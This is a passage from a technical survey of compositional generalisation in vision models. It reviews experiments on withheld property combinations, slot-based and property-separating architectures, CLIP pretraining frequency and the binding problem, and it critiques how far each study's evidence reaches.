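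- Ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of sizes and one range of angles. Splitting each of the five properties (shape, size, angle and the two coordinates of position) into three ranges gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks, and training left out only this one.
- Squares in the right half of the picture, after training with squares on the left and other shapes on both sides.
- Any shape in the right half, after training with that half always empty.

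Every model could redraw the ellipses, but none could redraw the squares or the shapes in the empty half. Failure on the empty half is weak evidence about recombination, because no shape had appeared there in training. The squares are a fair test, because the networks had seen squares and right-hand positions separately. How well a model separated the properties affected only the way it failed. Models with well-separated properties drew the most similar shape they had seen in that position, while the others drew a blob in the right place.

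Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every property. It still could not draw a square on the right. This fits the proofs about generators, in which the training pictures determine the missing ones only if the decoder is restricted in how it combines slots. Redrawing may be harder than recognition, though, so a network might recognise a square it can't draw.

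A network can succeed on the withheld ellipses by similarity alone, because each one looks almost the same as an ellipse at a neighbouring angle or position. Montero and colleagues suspect that all their models worked this way. Earlier work had reported, for example, a model that drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling without having been trained on that combination. A success like this is weak evidence of recombination if the training set contains many pictures very similar to the withheld one.

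*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) reported similar failures. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), one possible cause of both sets of failures is that the models did not divide images into parts.

### More pictures or more pairings

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) trained convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, to name an object's category and viewpoint. Some pairings of category and viewpoint were withheld from training; one might be a car seen from behind. The study kept the number of training pictures constant and varied the number of pairings they covered. With more pairings in the training set, accuracy rose on unseen pairings and fell on seen ones, presumably because each seen pairing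 then had fewer pictures.

Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, also did much better on unseen pairings than one network that shared its layers between the two tasks, though sharing helped on familiar pairings. This may be because a shared network more easily uses viewpoint as a clue to category, which helps only when the pairing is familiar.

Uselis and colleagues, whose theorem about additive layouts appears in the previous section, ran the most systematic comparison of data quantity and variety. In their training sets, each of two properties has n values, and each value appears with k values of the other property. Each pairing appears in many pictures that differ in other properties. For example, eight pairings shown in eight positions and twelve rotations would give 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 pictures.

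They mostly trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, to name both properties of each picture. The pictures included coloured handwritten digits, hearts of different sizes and angles, and computer-generated animals in different settings. As in their probe tests, they kept whichever version of the network did best on the withheld pairings, so the scores are optimistic.

When each property had three values and each value was paired with two partners in training, the network was almost perfect on the six pairings it had seen. On the other three, its accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The network probably used colour to rule out digits. If red appeared with 1 and 4 but never with 7 in training, red was good evidence against 7, and this would mislead the network when it was tested on a red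 7. On each kind of picture, the network did much better on at least one property. Its accuracy fell by only 3% for the angle of invented shapes and 17% for object colour in a set of 3D scenes.

### Four times as many pictures

To test whether more data would help, Uselis and colleagues trained networks on three values, each paired with one partner. They increased the training set from 7,500 pictures to 30,000 for the digits and 3D scenes, and up to 120,000 for the hearts and invented shapes. Accuracy on unseen pairings still dropped by 60–80%.

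This experiment is less informative than it looks, because any network is almost certain to fail. When each colour appears with exactly one digit, no number of pictures could teach the network which label refers to the colour, as in the toy grid with only four cells filled.

The researchers ran a fairer version on photographs of objects from the MPI3D collection, using three colours and three shapes and showing each colour with two of the shapes. These six pairings connect all the colours and shapes, so a learner that assumed an additive layout could work out the other three. More photographs of the same pairings still did not help. This is better evidence for their claim about data quantity than the earlier version, although it comes from a single collection.

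### More partners for each value

Adding pairings helped much more. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairings for the ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Pictures | Partners seen per value | Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
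| Invented shapes | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Invented shapes | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not reported | 57.3% |

The digit training sets were the same size, so doubling the number of partners cut the pictures per pairing from about 1,500 to 750, yet the ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 29 points. Variety is not always enough, though. On the invented shapes, even with 182 of the 196 pairings in training, the ResNet-50 was wrong a fifth of the time on the other 14, and a transformer did no better with 120,000 pictures than with 60,000.

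Accuracy also rose when the number of values grew and the number of partners per value stayed the same, even though the network then saw a smaller share of the possible pairings. With two partners each, three values give 6 of 9 pairings (67%), while ten values give 20 of 100 (20%). Accuracy therefore can't depend only on the share of pairings seen. Perhaps a network with many values to learn gains less from memorising which ones go together.

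### What changes inside the network

Uselis and colleagues then examined the representations of these networks. They trained linear probes on pictures of all the pairings, including the withheld ones, to find out whether the information was there at all. They also measured how close the layout came to linear factorisation, using the R² score described in the previous section. They describe three phases:

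| Share of pairings in training | Probe trained on all pairings | Layout | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Tangled | About the level of guessing |
| Roughly 25–75% | 100% | Starting to become additive | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8, with steps for the two properties nearly perpendicular | Above 90% for most kinds of picture |

The boundaries are approximate. The paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%, and accuracy rises steadily with the share of pairings, so "phase" may suggest sharper changes than there were. The middle row is the most useful because it shows that both properties can be decodable while the readouts the networks learned in training still fail on many new pairings.

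The theorem about additive layouts shows that 20 pairings are enough in a ten-by-ten grid if the layout is already additive. In these experiments, however, the layout became strongly additive only when the network had seen more than about 75% of the pairings, so a network trained from scratch may need most of the grid before it can benefit from the theorem. Dekker and colleagues' participants often managed with nine cues out of 25, but they could already tell colours and shapes apart, whereas these networks had to learn that from the training pictures.

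These results do not settle whether an additive layout causes better generalisation either, because more varied training data produced both.

### Unseen sequences of steps

COGITAO extends the test from properties to operations. The pictures are grids of up to 20 by 20 coloured cells containing a few objects. The model receives a starting grid and the names of a sequence of operations in order, and has to produce the grid that results from applying them to every object. There are 28 operations, such as moving up, rotating by 90 degrees and cropping.

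Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four kinds of transformer, each with about a million adjustable weights, on 100,000 examples per experiment. In one experiment, the training set covers moving up, rotating and mirroring, alone and in two-step sequences, but leaves out sequences that combine moving up with rotating. The test uses only those omitted sequences. The table gives the percentage of grids with every cell correct, averaged over five versions of each experiment, as a range across the four models. The experiments in the last five rows use a single operation and change the grid instead.

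| What is new in the test | Familiar test grids | New test grids |
|---|---|---|
| A two-step sequence | 16.5–81.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Three steps, after training on one and two | 29.4–84.1% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Three or four objects instead of one or two | 93.8–99.5% | 78.9–90.1% |
| Larger grids | 82.0–98.5% | 2.1–77.0% |
| Larger objects | 57.6–92.0% | 22.5–27.2% |
| Asymmetric, multicoloured objects | 46.2–86.9% | 19.0–37.5% |
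| All four of these changes to the grid | 70.0–95.0% | 0.0–10.1% |

The models handled extra objects fairly well but could hardly handle unseen sequences at all. They could learn the individual operations fairly well, since each kind of model reached about 80% accuracy or better on every type of operation when trained on that type alone with 100,000 examples.

One wrong cell makes the whole grid count as a failure, but near misses do not explain the scores of zero. In follow-up runs with one of the models, over 90% of all cells were correct, but most of those were empty background. Only 29–46% of the cells that belonged to objects were correct. Some models also kept applying a sequence they had practised. In one run, 73% of the answers matched a training sequence instead of the one requested, though in other runs the figure was between 0% and 17%.

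Accuracy on the unseen two-step sequence stayed between 0.0% and 0.1% even with ten times as many different examples and the same total amount of training. The models partly succeeded on an easier version that used only movements, scoring 30–51% on unseen sequences and 50–78% on familiar ones, but accuracy did not rise steadily with more examples there either. Enlarging the models from 1 million to 25 million weights brought no noticeable gain.

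Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the models are structurally unable to generalise compositionally, because each of these experiments uses only three operations. Three operations make at most twelve one- and two-step sequences, and the experimenters withhold at least one, so a model trains on no more than eleven. Even a million examples of eleven sequences have very little variety, and a network can memorise each sequence as a separate procedure. The experiments show that these networks do not recombine operations after such narrow training, but they do not show that the networks are incapable of it.

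### The case that scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained plain networks, with no special structure for combining things, on large families of artificial tasks. Each task combines a few *modules* from a fixed set. The inputs are lists of random numbers and not images, and the correct answer for an input x is

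f(x) = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …) x)

- Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on are tables of weights, one for each module in the task.
- z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the modules, from 0.5 to 1.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Ω is a final table of weights that all tasks share.

The network received x and a description of the task, and had to predict f(x). When there were 16 modules and each task used up to three, large enough networks predicted the answers on withheld tasks almost perfectly, with R² between 0.95 and 1.00. This held whether the description was a list of strengths, a sentence or a few worked examples.

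Redhardt and colleagues use "scaling data" to mean increasing the number of different tasks. They added modules, combined more modules in each task, or withheld a smaller share of the tasks. The networks received fresh inputs throughout training, so examples of each task were never scarce. Uselis and colleagues would call this variety rather than quantity, and the two groups agree that variety helps.

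The papers also agree that coverage matters. Redhardt and colleagues state that not every type of scaling works. They found that networks fail when one group of modules never appears together with the rest, which is the same problem as the two-block grid in the previous section. They prove that no learner can avoid this failure, because several different task families would produce identical training data. Generalisation also suffered when a few modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few appeared unusually often.

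They argue that larger networks help because, with many modules, the general solution is much simpler than memorising. A network that memorises every task needs more capacity as the number of combinations rapidly increases, but they prove that a network can compute all the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They have not proved that ordinary training finds this solution, although it usually did in their experiments.

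This may explain why larger models did better in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments but not in Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues'. A network can easily memorise eleven sequences, so extra capacity does not push it towards the general rule. An experimenter could test this explanation by training on several hundred of the 784 two-step sequences that COGITAO's 28 operations form and withholding the rest. If larger models still gained nothing, the explanation would be wrong, and the difference would more likely lie in the kind of task. Redhardt and colleagues' modules combine by simple addition before the ReLU step, which is much easier than applying operations in the right order.

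### How much variety is enough

Even when variety works, learners may need a lot of it. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns (180 commands), they succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns (48 commands), they succeeded on 29%. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands in the larger vocabulary and four in the smaller one. As with the grids of Uselis and colleagues, a larger vocabulary helped even though the share of combinations in training did not rise.

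However, a larger vocabulary also needs more data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much training data language-model-style networks needed for tasks with two or three chained steps. The amount grew roughly as the number of symbols raised to a power between 2.1 and 2.6, so doubling the symbols multiplied the data needed by about four to six. The power was similar for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. These tasks use symbols rather than pictures, so the exact numbers may not carry over to vision.

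Uselis and colleagues counted how often adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and found that most pairs never appear. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. A larger collection of the same kind would probably add many images of common pairs but only a few new pairs.

Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the frozen representations of models pretrained on large datasets, including CLIP and DINO. All of these models did better on withheld pairings than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, though some of that lead may come from pairings that were already in their pretraining data.

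## Experiments with models built to separate objects and properties

The networks in the previous section had little in their design to make them treat a scene as separate things, and they could recombine what they had learned only after training on very varied pictures. Several groups have instead designed networks to separate either the objects in a scene or the properties of one object.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

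Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced what has become the standard way to give each object its own slot. An ordinary encoder first turns the picture into many short lists of numbers, one for each small patch. Slot Attention then sorts the patches into a fixed number of slots:

1. Give each slot a random starting list of numbers, drawn from one learned distribution that all slots share.
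2. Calculate a score M for every pairing of a patch with a slot. The score is high when a learned weighted sum of the patch's numbers resembles a learned weighted sum of the slot's numbers.
3. Turn each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Average the patches for each slot, weighted by its shares, and use a small learned network to update the slot with the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually three times in all.

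The share of patch i that goes to slot j is

share(i, j) = exp(M(i, j)) / (exp(M(i, 1)) + exp(M(i, 2)) + …)

Suppose a patch from a red ball scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slots B and C. Slot A's share of the patch is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79, and the other two get 0.11 each. The slots compete because a larger share for one leaves less for the others. After the update, slot A resembles the ball's patches more closely, so its scores with them rise in the next round. In ordinary attention, the shares add up to 1 across the patches instead, so several slots can take the same patch.

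Because all slots use the same learned weights, any slot can hold any object, and a user can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on computer-drawn scenes of up to six objects, then tested it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. It still separated the objects well, and running it for more than three rounds improved the results.

The model learned without labels. A decoder drew a picture and a mask from each slot and combined them all into one image, and training reduced the pixel difference between this image and the original. On the six-object scenes, the model's division of the image scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects, where a random division scores about 0. A network that computed the slots directly from the whole image, without the competition, scored 60.4.

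Colour probably made it easier for the model to separate objects. On drawings of flat shapes, it scored 91.3 when the shapes were coloured but only 69.4 when they were white on black. Locatello and colleagues expected the model to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds.

### Slots on top of a pretrained encoder

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found that Slot Attention did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks on computer-generated scenes with realistic objects. On photographs, it produced groupings that had little to do with objects. Making the network larger did not fix this. The paper's explanation is that a model trained to match pixels can remove most of its error by getting the colours right, but colours identify objects only in very simple scenes.

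Its alternative, DINOSAUR, changes what the slots have to rebuild. A frozen copy of DINO, the encoder trained on images without labels, turns the picture into patch features h. Slot Attention groups these into slots. From each slot, a decoder predicts features for every patch, along with a weight for how far that slot accounts for the patch, and the weighted sum is y. Training then reduces

‖y − h‖²

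The pretrained features vary little within an object, even when its colours vary a lot, so the most efficient way to store them in a few slots is to use roughly one slot per object. DINOSAUR was the first model of this kind to find objects in everyday photographs without labels. When the researchers continued training the pretrained encoder along with the slots, the slots stopped focusing on objects. The slots therefore reorganise the frozen encoder's features and cannot restore information that the encoder has lost.

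### Slots against plain encoders

Finding an object's outline does not require recognising it in a new combination. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested the link directly. They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three synthetic worlds:

- CLEVRTex has 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, which make 192 types of object.
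- Super-CLEVR has toy-like vehicles that vary in five properties.
- MOVi-C has 36 household objects, such as toasters and frying pans, in three sizes.

In each world they withheld 20% of the object types for testing. The training scenes used 80%, 40% or 20% of all types ("easy", "medium" and "hard"), always with 40,000 pictures. Super-CLEVR has so many combinations that even 20% was too easy, so they used 10%, 5% and 1% there.

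For each image, a *reader* network received the image's representation and a question about the number, properties or relations of the objects, and chose an answer. The small reader had two layers and the large one five. The table gives accuracy on the withheld objects of CLEVRTex. In the last column, the reader received a list of each object's true properties instead of an image representation. Readers given only the questions were about 42% accurate.

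| Reader | Object types in training | Plain DINOv2 | Slots on DINOv2 | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 154 (easy) | 69.5% | 76.5% | 94.6% |
| Small | about 77 (medium) | 58.8% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| Small | about 38 (hard) | 50.0% | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Large | about 154 (easy) | 85.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| Large | about 77 (medium) | 70.3% | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Large | about 38 (hard) | 55.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |

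Slots helped the small reader on every split, most on the medium one, where they added about 12 points. With the large reader, the plain encoder was 2.9 points ahead on the easy split, but that lead may be due only to the number of slots. Kapl and colleagues used seven by default, one for each possible object and one for the background. With eleven, the slot model reached 85.7% and matched the plain encoder.

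The gains were much smaller in the other two worlds. With DINOv2, slots changed the small reader's accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points and the large reader's by −3.5 to +0.4. Accuracy on MOVi-C's withheld objects was only 51–60% for either representation, compared with about 48% from the questions alone, so slots had little success to improve on. Slots on SigLIP2, Google's newer image-and-text encoder, helped the small reader in all nine comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.7 points.

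A representation could be easier to learn from simply because it is smaller. DINOv2 gives the reader 256 lists of numbers and the slot model only seven, so the reader needs about four times as much compute per training step with the plain encoder. Kapl and colleagues therefore added a learned layer that condensed DINOv2's output to seven lists, and adjusted the number of training steps to match the compute. On the medium split of CLEVRTex, the small reader then got 54.1%, worse than with the full output and far below the slots. On the easy split of Super-CLEVR, the plain encoder needed one and a half times the reader compute to match the slots' best score, and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead.

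These budgets count only the reader's compute, not the 300,000 steps that trained each slot model on pictures from the same synthetic world. The plain encoder had no such training, so some of the slots' advantage may come from earlier exposure to the rendered pictures.

### Failures that remain with perfect perception

The last column of the table shows the study's most important control, a large reader given the true properties. It correctly answered at least 99.6% of questions about familiar objects at every level of variety, but only 76.2% of questions about withheld objects after training on 38 types. Because the reader did not have to perceive the properties, this 23-point drop came entirely from how it learned to use them.

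A likely reason is that the reader learned shortcuts between properties. CLEVRTex has 24 combinations of size and material, so with 38 object types, each combination has fewer than two shapes on average. A reader could often predict the shape from the size and material, and this would cause errors on withheld objects however good the encoder was.

On the medium split, the reader given the objects' true properties lost only about 2 percentage points when the objects were new. The plain encoder's reader fell from 93.4% to 70.3%, and the slot model's from 89.9% to 73.3%. Most of the loss on this split must therefore come from the representations, or from how hard they are to read. The hard split is a poor test of vision because every method comes close to failing on it and much of the failure comes after perception.

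The control also suggests why slots help less than their name implies. Slots separate objects from one another, but the withheld combinations are of properties within a single object, and each slot still stores its object's shape, size and material together as 256 numbers. Slots also collect each object's patches for the reader model, but a larger reader can learn to do this itself.

The variety of training pictures mattered more than their number here too. Nearly every model trained on 16,384 pictures from the easy split did at least as well on withheld objects as the same model trained on 40,000 pictures from the medium split.

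### Inverting a decoder

Brady and colleagues proved that the preferences needed for recombination are easier to build into a decoder than an encoder. They also tested whether this matters in practice, using 43,520 realistic computer-generated pictures that covered 32 kinds of animal, 10 backgrounds and 5 colours or textures. They trained encoders from scratch, either with labels or by redrawing the pictures through a decoder. They counted an answer as correct only if the network named everything in the picture correctly.

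| New in the test | Pictures in training / test | Slot Attention, trained with labels | Transformer, trained with labels | Transformer, trained by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 / 32,000 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 / 16,000 | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 21,760 / 21,760 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Every encoder scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. On new backgrounds, the encoders trained with labels did no better than chance. They had probably learned which animals go with which backgrounds, much as the digit networks in the previous section may have used colour to rule out digits. New pairs of animals were easy, presumably because the animals never overlapped, so each pixel depended on only one of them.

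Brady and colleagues then used the decoder for *replay*, a method that Wiedemer and colleagues had tried on simple shapes. In replay, the encoder trains on images that the decoder generates from reshuffled slots. This raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4% without additional outside images. Accuracy still reached 78.5% with a decoder that had no penalty for mixing slots.

In *search*, the model works on one test picture x at a time. It starts from the encoder's guess ẑ, draws the picture that this guess implies, and adjusts ẑ over several hundred steps to reduce

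‖x − f̂(ẑ)‖²

where f̂ is the decoder. Search improved accuracy further on new backgrounds. It also helped on new textures, where replay can't be used because each animal shares a slot with its texture, so shuffling slots never produces a blue elephant. The search also had a second goal, which favoured slots that the label classifier was confident about. Some of the gain may therefore come from the classifier and not from the decoder.

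The slots seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with an undivided list of numbers and an ordinary decoder, search brought much smaller gains.

These gains take a lot of computing time. A training step took about 55 milliseconds for an encoder alone and 366 with a decoder, so 300,000 steps with a decoder take roughly 30 hours. Replay adds 15,000 steps of 170 milliseconds, or about 43 minutes, but is done only once, while search must be repeated for every new picture. At 215 milliseconds per step for a batch of 32 pictures, 700 steps of search take nearly five seconds per picture, whereas Lee and DiCarlo's participants saw each object for a fifth of a second. Search in this form is too slow for a car or a robot, and people are unlikely to use it when they see something at a glance.

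### A separate branch for each property

Slots do little to separate colour from shape within one object. The most direct remedy is to train a separate network for each property, which had already helped with unseen pairings of object category and viewpoint. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested this on six image datasets in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, as part of a comparison that took more than 5,000 training runs.

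They first defined an index, c, to measure the difficulty of a withheld combination. It is the smallest number of properties that any test picture shares with its nearest training picture. If the properties are size, shape and colour, training with c = 2 might leave out small blue cubes but include other small cubes, other blue cubes and small blue spheres. A network can pass this test even if it has learned "blue cube" as a single thing. With c = 1, training also leaves out pairs of these properties, such as blue cubes of any size, so the network has to represent blue and cube separately.

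Accuracy generally rose with c. On two of the simplest collections, most models were almost perfect for c = 2 and above but struggled at c = 1. When c was 0, the test included property values that had never appeared in training, and every model failed. Earlier studies had used different values of c without saying so, which explains some of their disagreements. Differences in c may be why Montero and colleagues' models could redraw the withheld ellipses but not the withheld squares.

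Fully separate networks beat the best ordinary design by 21 points on average, but they multiply the size of the model by the number of properties. *Attribute Invariant Networks* give each property its own first layer and final classifier, and share everything in between. The table shows accuracy on withheld combinations for four of the six collections, with a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, as the base.

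| Model | Extra weights | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all properties | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Separate first layers | 6.4–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Fully separate networks | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers added 23 points on average across all six collections. A 55-point gain on I-RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzle figures, raised this average considerably. On the MPI3D photographs, full separation was still 17 points better.

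The theorem for these networks guarantees less independence than their name suggests. It shows that an error in naming the colour never changes the first layer for shape. But that layer receives the whole picture, including colour, so the shape answer can still depend on colour if the two are correlated in the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues accept that neither design guarantees independence, and even the fully separate networks got fewer than half the withheld combinations right on Cars3D.

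In this comparison, networks pretrained on labelled photographs generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, whereas Brady and colleagues found that pretraining helped. The difference may come from the images used, since features learned from photographs should be more useful for realistic animals than for flat shapes and puzzle figures. The two groups also used different kinds of pretraining, so this is only a guess.

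### One question at a time

Another way to keep properties apart is to extract them one at a time. *Human-like scene interpretation by a guided counterstream processing* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with two streams, loosely based on connections in the brain's visual cortex. The first stream processes the picture from pixels upwards. An instruction, such as "glasses" for "person 7", then travels down the second stream from the top, changing the activity at every level. A second upward pass over the same picture produces the answer.

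In one experiment, each picture showed two people who varied in properties such as hairstyle, shirt and glasses. Training left out certain pairings of person and property. The comparison network was almost identical but received the instruction only at its last stage, so it had to extract every property of both people at once.

With 1,600 training pictures, the guided model reached 85% accuracy on the missing pairings. The unguided model, given 6,400, learned the familiar pairings but stayed close to chance on the missing ones. The larger training set is the fairer comparison because Ullman and colleagues chose 1,600 as the smallest number with which their own model succeeded.

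The same happened when the task was to name a given character's neighbour among 24 handwritten characters. With only six characters, the unguided network generalised partially. When the researchers left out 60% of the pairs, its accuracy fell to 3%, while the guided model's stayed high. Giving the instruction together with the picture, instead of from the top, worked about as well but needed many more examples. Guidance before the final stage therefore seems to matter more than the downward stream itself.

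Ullman and colleagues conclude that attention helps a system cope with limited capacity and, by selecting one thing early, also lets it handle new combinations. This may be because a network asked only about glasses can apply the same procedure to any person, while a network that reports everything together can rely on pairings from its training. People's attention may work this way, but the experiments compared only networks.

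The model can also answer longer questions by chaining instructions. To find what the woman facing a girl is holding, it locates people one by one, checks whom they face, and then looks for the held object. Someone still has to supply the goal, and the training pictures need complete labels for people, objects and relations. The model scored 94.4% at recognising a relation between two things, compared with 59.9% for BLIP, a 2022 vision-language model. However, the researchers fine-tuned BLIP only on recognising the people and objects in these scenes, while their own model was also trained on the relations.

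### Do the gains carry over to photographs?

None of these experiments withheld combinations from ordinary photographs, whose properties nobody has fully listed. The closest images to these were the controlled photographs in MPI3D. Kapl and colleagues tested their MOVi-C models on backgrounds absent from training, and accuracy hardly changed, but those backgrounds were also synthetic.

The evidence from photographs is about slots in general. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 question-answering models on 15 kinds of representation, using three synthetic collections and two collections of photographs. Large pretrained encoders, used without adjustment, did about as well as the best slot models but usually needed larger question-answering models and more compute. Slots on top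 of a pretrained encoder did as well or better with less compute. For one of the photograph collections, the researchers kept only questions answered by yes, no or a small number. The results support slots as an efficient summary of a real scene, but they don't show better recombination because the tests did not withhold combinations from training.

Slots can also transfer to images with a new appearance. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) reports that a slot model trained on natural images picks out meaningful regions in artworks, but it illustrates this with example pictures, which are weaker evidence than a measured score.

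Choosing the number of slots is harder for photographs than for synthetic scenes, because photographs vary far more in how many objects they show and the boundaries between objects are often unclear. With only five slots for scenes of up to six objects, the large reader's accuracy on withheld CLEVRTex objects fell from 82.5% to 71.9% on the easy split. Models with separate branches for properties have a similar problem, since someone has to list and label the properties first.

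Large-scale pretraining makes these choices unnecessary. In Brady and colleagues' experiments, encoders that started from DINOv2 or SigLIP2 did well on animals against new backgrounds without replay or search, and the gains tended to grow with the size of the pretraining collection. But as in the earlier probe tests, the pretraining images may have included some of the withheld combinations.

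## Models trained on web images: naming objects and matching properties to them

If a pretrained encoder's training set is public, researchers can check which combinations it contains. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this for sets of objects.

### Objects that never appeared together

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions, and both produce vectors with the same number of entries. The score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of the other images in the batch. A user can then search a photo collection by typing a caption and sorting the photos by score.

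Wiedemer and colleagues listed 945 nouns from the captions of two standard photograph collections, with about 1,000 and 5,000 pictures. In the training set of each model they tested, they counted an object as present in an example only if the caption named it and an automatic tagging program found it in the picture. They then picked out the test captions whose objects had each occurred in training, but never all in the same example. These made up 17–44% of the captions, depending on the training set.

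The models found the right photograph for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. The gap was somewhat wider when they had to find the right caption for a photograph, but performance was still high. The pattern held for several network designs and for training sets of 3 million to 400 million examples.

They could also predict success from how often each object occurred on its own. For a caption with n objects that occurred f₁, f₂, … times in training, they used the geometric mean:

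f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

Suppose umbrellas occur a million times and accordions 100 times. The geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. The prediction for a photograph of an umbrella and an accordion is therefore the same as for two objects that each occurred 10,000 times. Adding pictures of the rarer object raises the mean much faster, since reaching 100,000 would take 9,900 more pictures of accordions or 99 million more pictures of umbrellas.

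They chose this mean because a very simple search engine would behave the same way. It would first find the pictures with an umbrella and then keep those that also have an accordion, so its chance of success would be the product of the two probabilities. CLIP seems to have learned separate concepts for the two objects, even though the same objects tend to appear together in web images.

This is good evidence that a model trained on web images can recombine objects, but the test is easier than "never together" suggests. Only the full set of objects in a caption has to be new, so the training data may have included every pair from a caption with four objects. A training picture that shows two objects doesn't count as having them together if its caption mentions only one. A model can also find the right photograph without knowing how the objects relate to each other. Wiedemer and colleagues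 expect similar results for a property of a single object, but not necessarily when several objects each have their own properties.

Networks trained from scratch on a few pairings did much worse in the experiments with withheld combinations. The variety in web images may explain the difference, since an object with thousands of web photographs has probably appeared next to hundreds of other things.

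### What a rare concept costs

A model that can recombine objects doesn't need examples of every pair, but it still needs a lot of examples of each object.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how many. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, counted each one in five training sets, and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

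accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

If b were 10 points, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 would add 10 points and require 900 more pictures. Going from 100,000 to a million would also add 10 points, but would require 900,000 more.

Models may do better on common concepts because the training set has more pictures of them that resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers took 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A model trained on the rest did much worse overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the number of times the concept appeared in the training data. The trend also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images. Frequency may not explain the whole trend, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize for other reasons. The test sets include many bird species and aircraft models that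 people also confuse.

Training on a larger crawl of the web gives limited gains, because most concepts are rare and the different training sets mostly lack the same ones. Even models trained on one or two billion images did clearly worse on a new test set of rare concepts. Recombination therefore works best with common objects and does little for an object the model has hardly ever seen, whereas people can often learn a new object from a single picture.

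### Why recognising the parts is not enough

A scene with a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue cube and a red ball. Someone who lists only the colours and shapes will describe both scenes identically. Telling them apart requires binding, which means knowing which colour goes with which shape.

Linear factorisation, which works well for one object, fails here. If a representation adds one vector per concept, both scenes get the same sum:

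u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(ball)

No later stage can distinguish the scenes, because the numbers are equal. The representation needs a value that depends on pairs of properties. For example, multiplying each object's redness by its cubeness and adding up the results gives 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision models largely use products of this kind to encode the binding information in their summary of an image. However, the summary contained less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects.

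Products are expensive, because a separate number for each pair loses the economy that made reusable concepts attractive.

People also make binding errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, and that attention joins them at one place at a time. Without enough attention, people can see an *illusory conjunction*, such as a blue circle and a red square when shown a red circle and a blue square.

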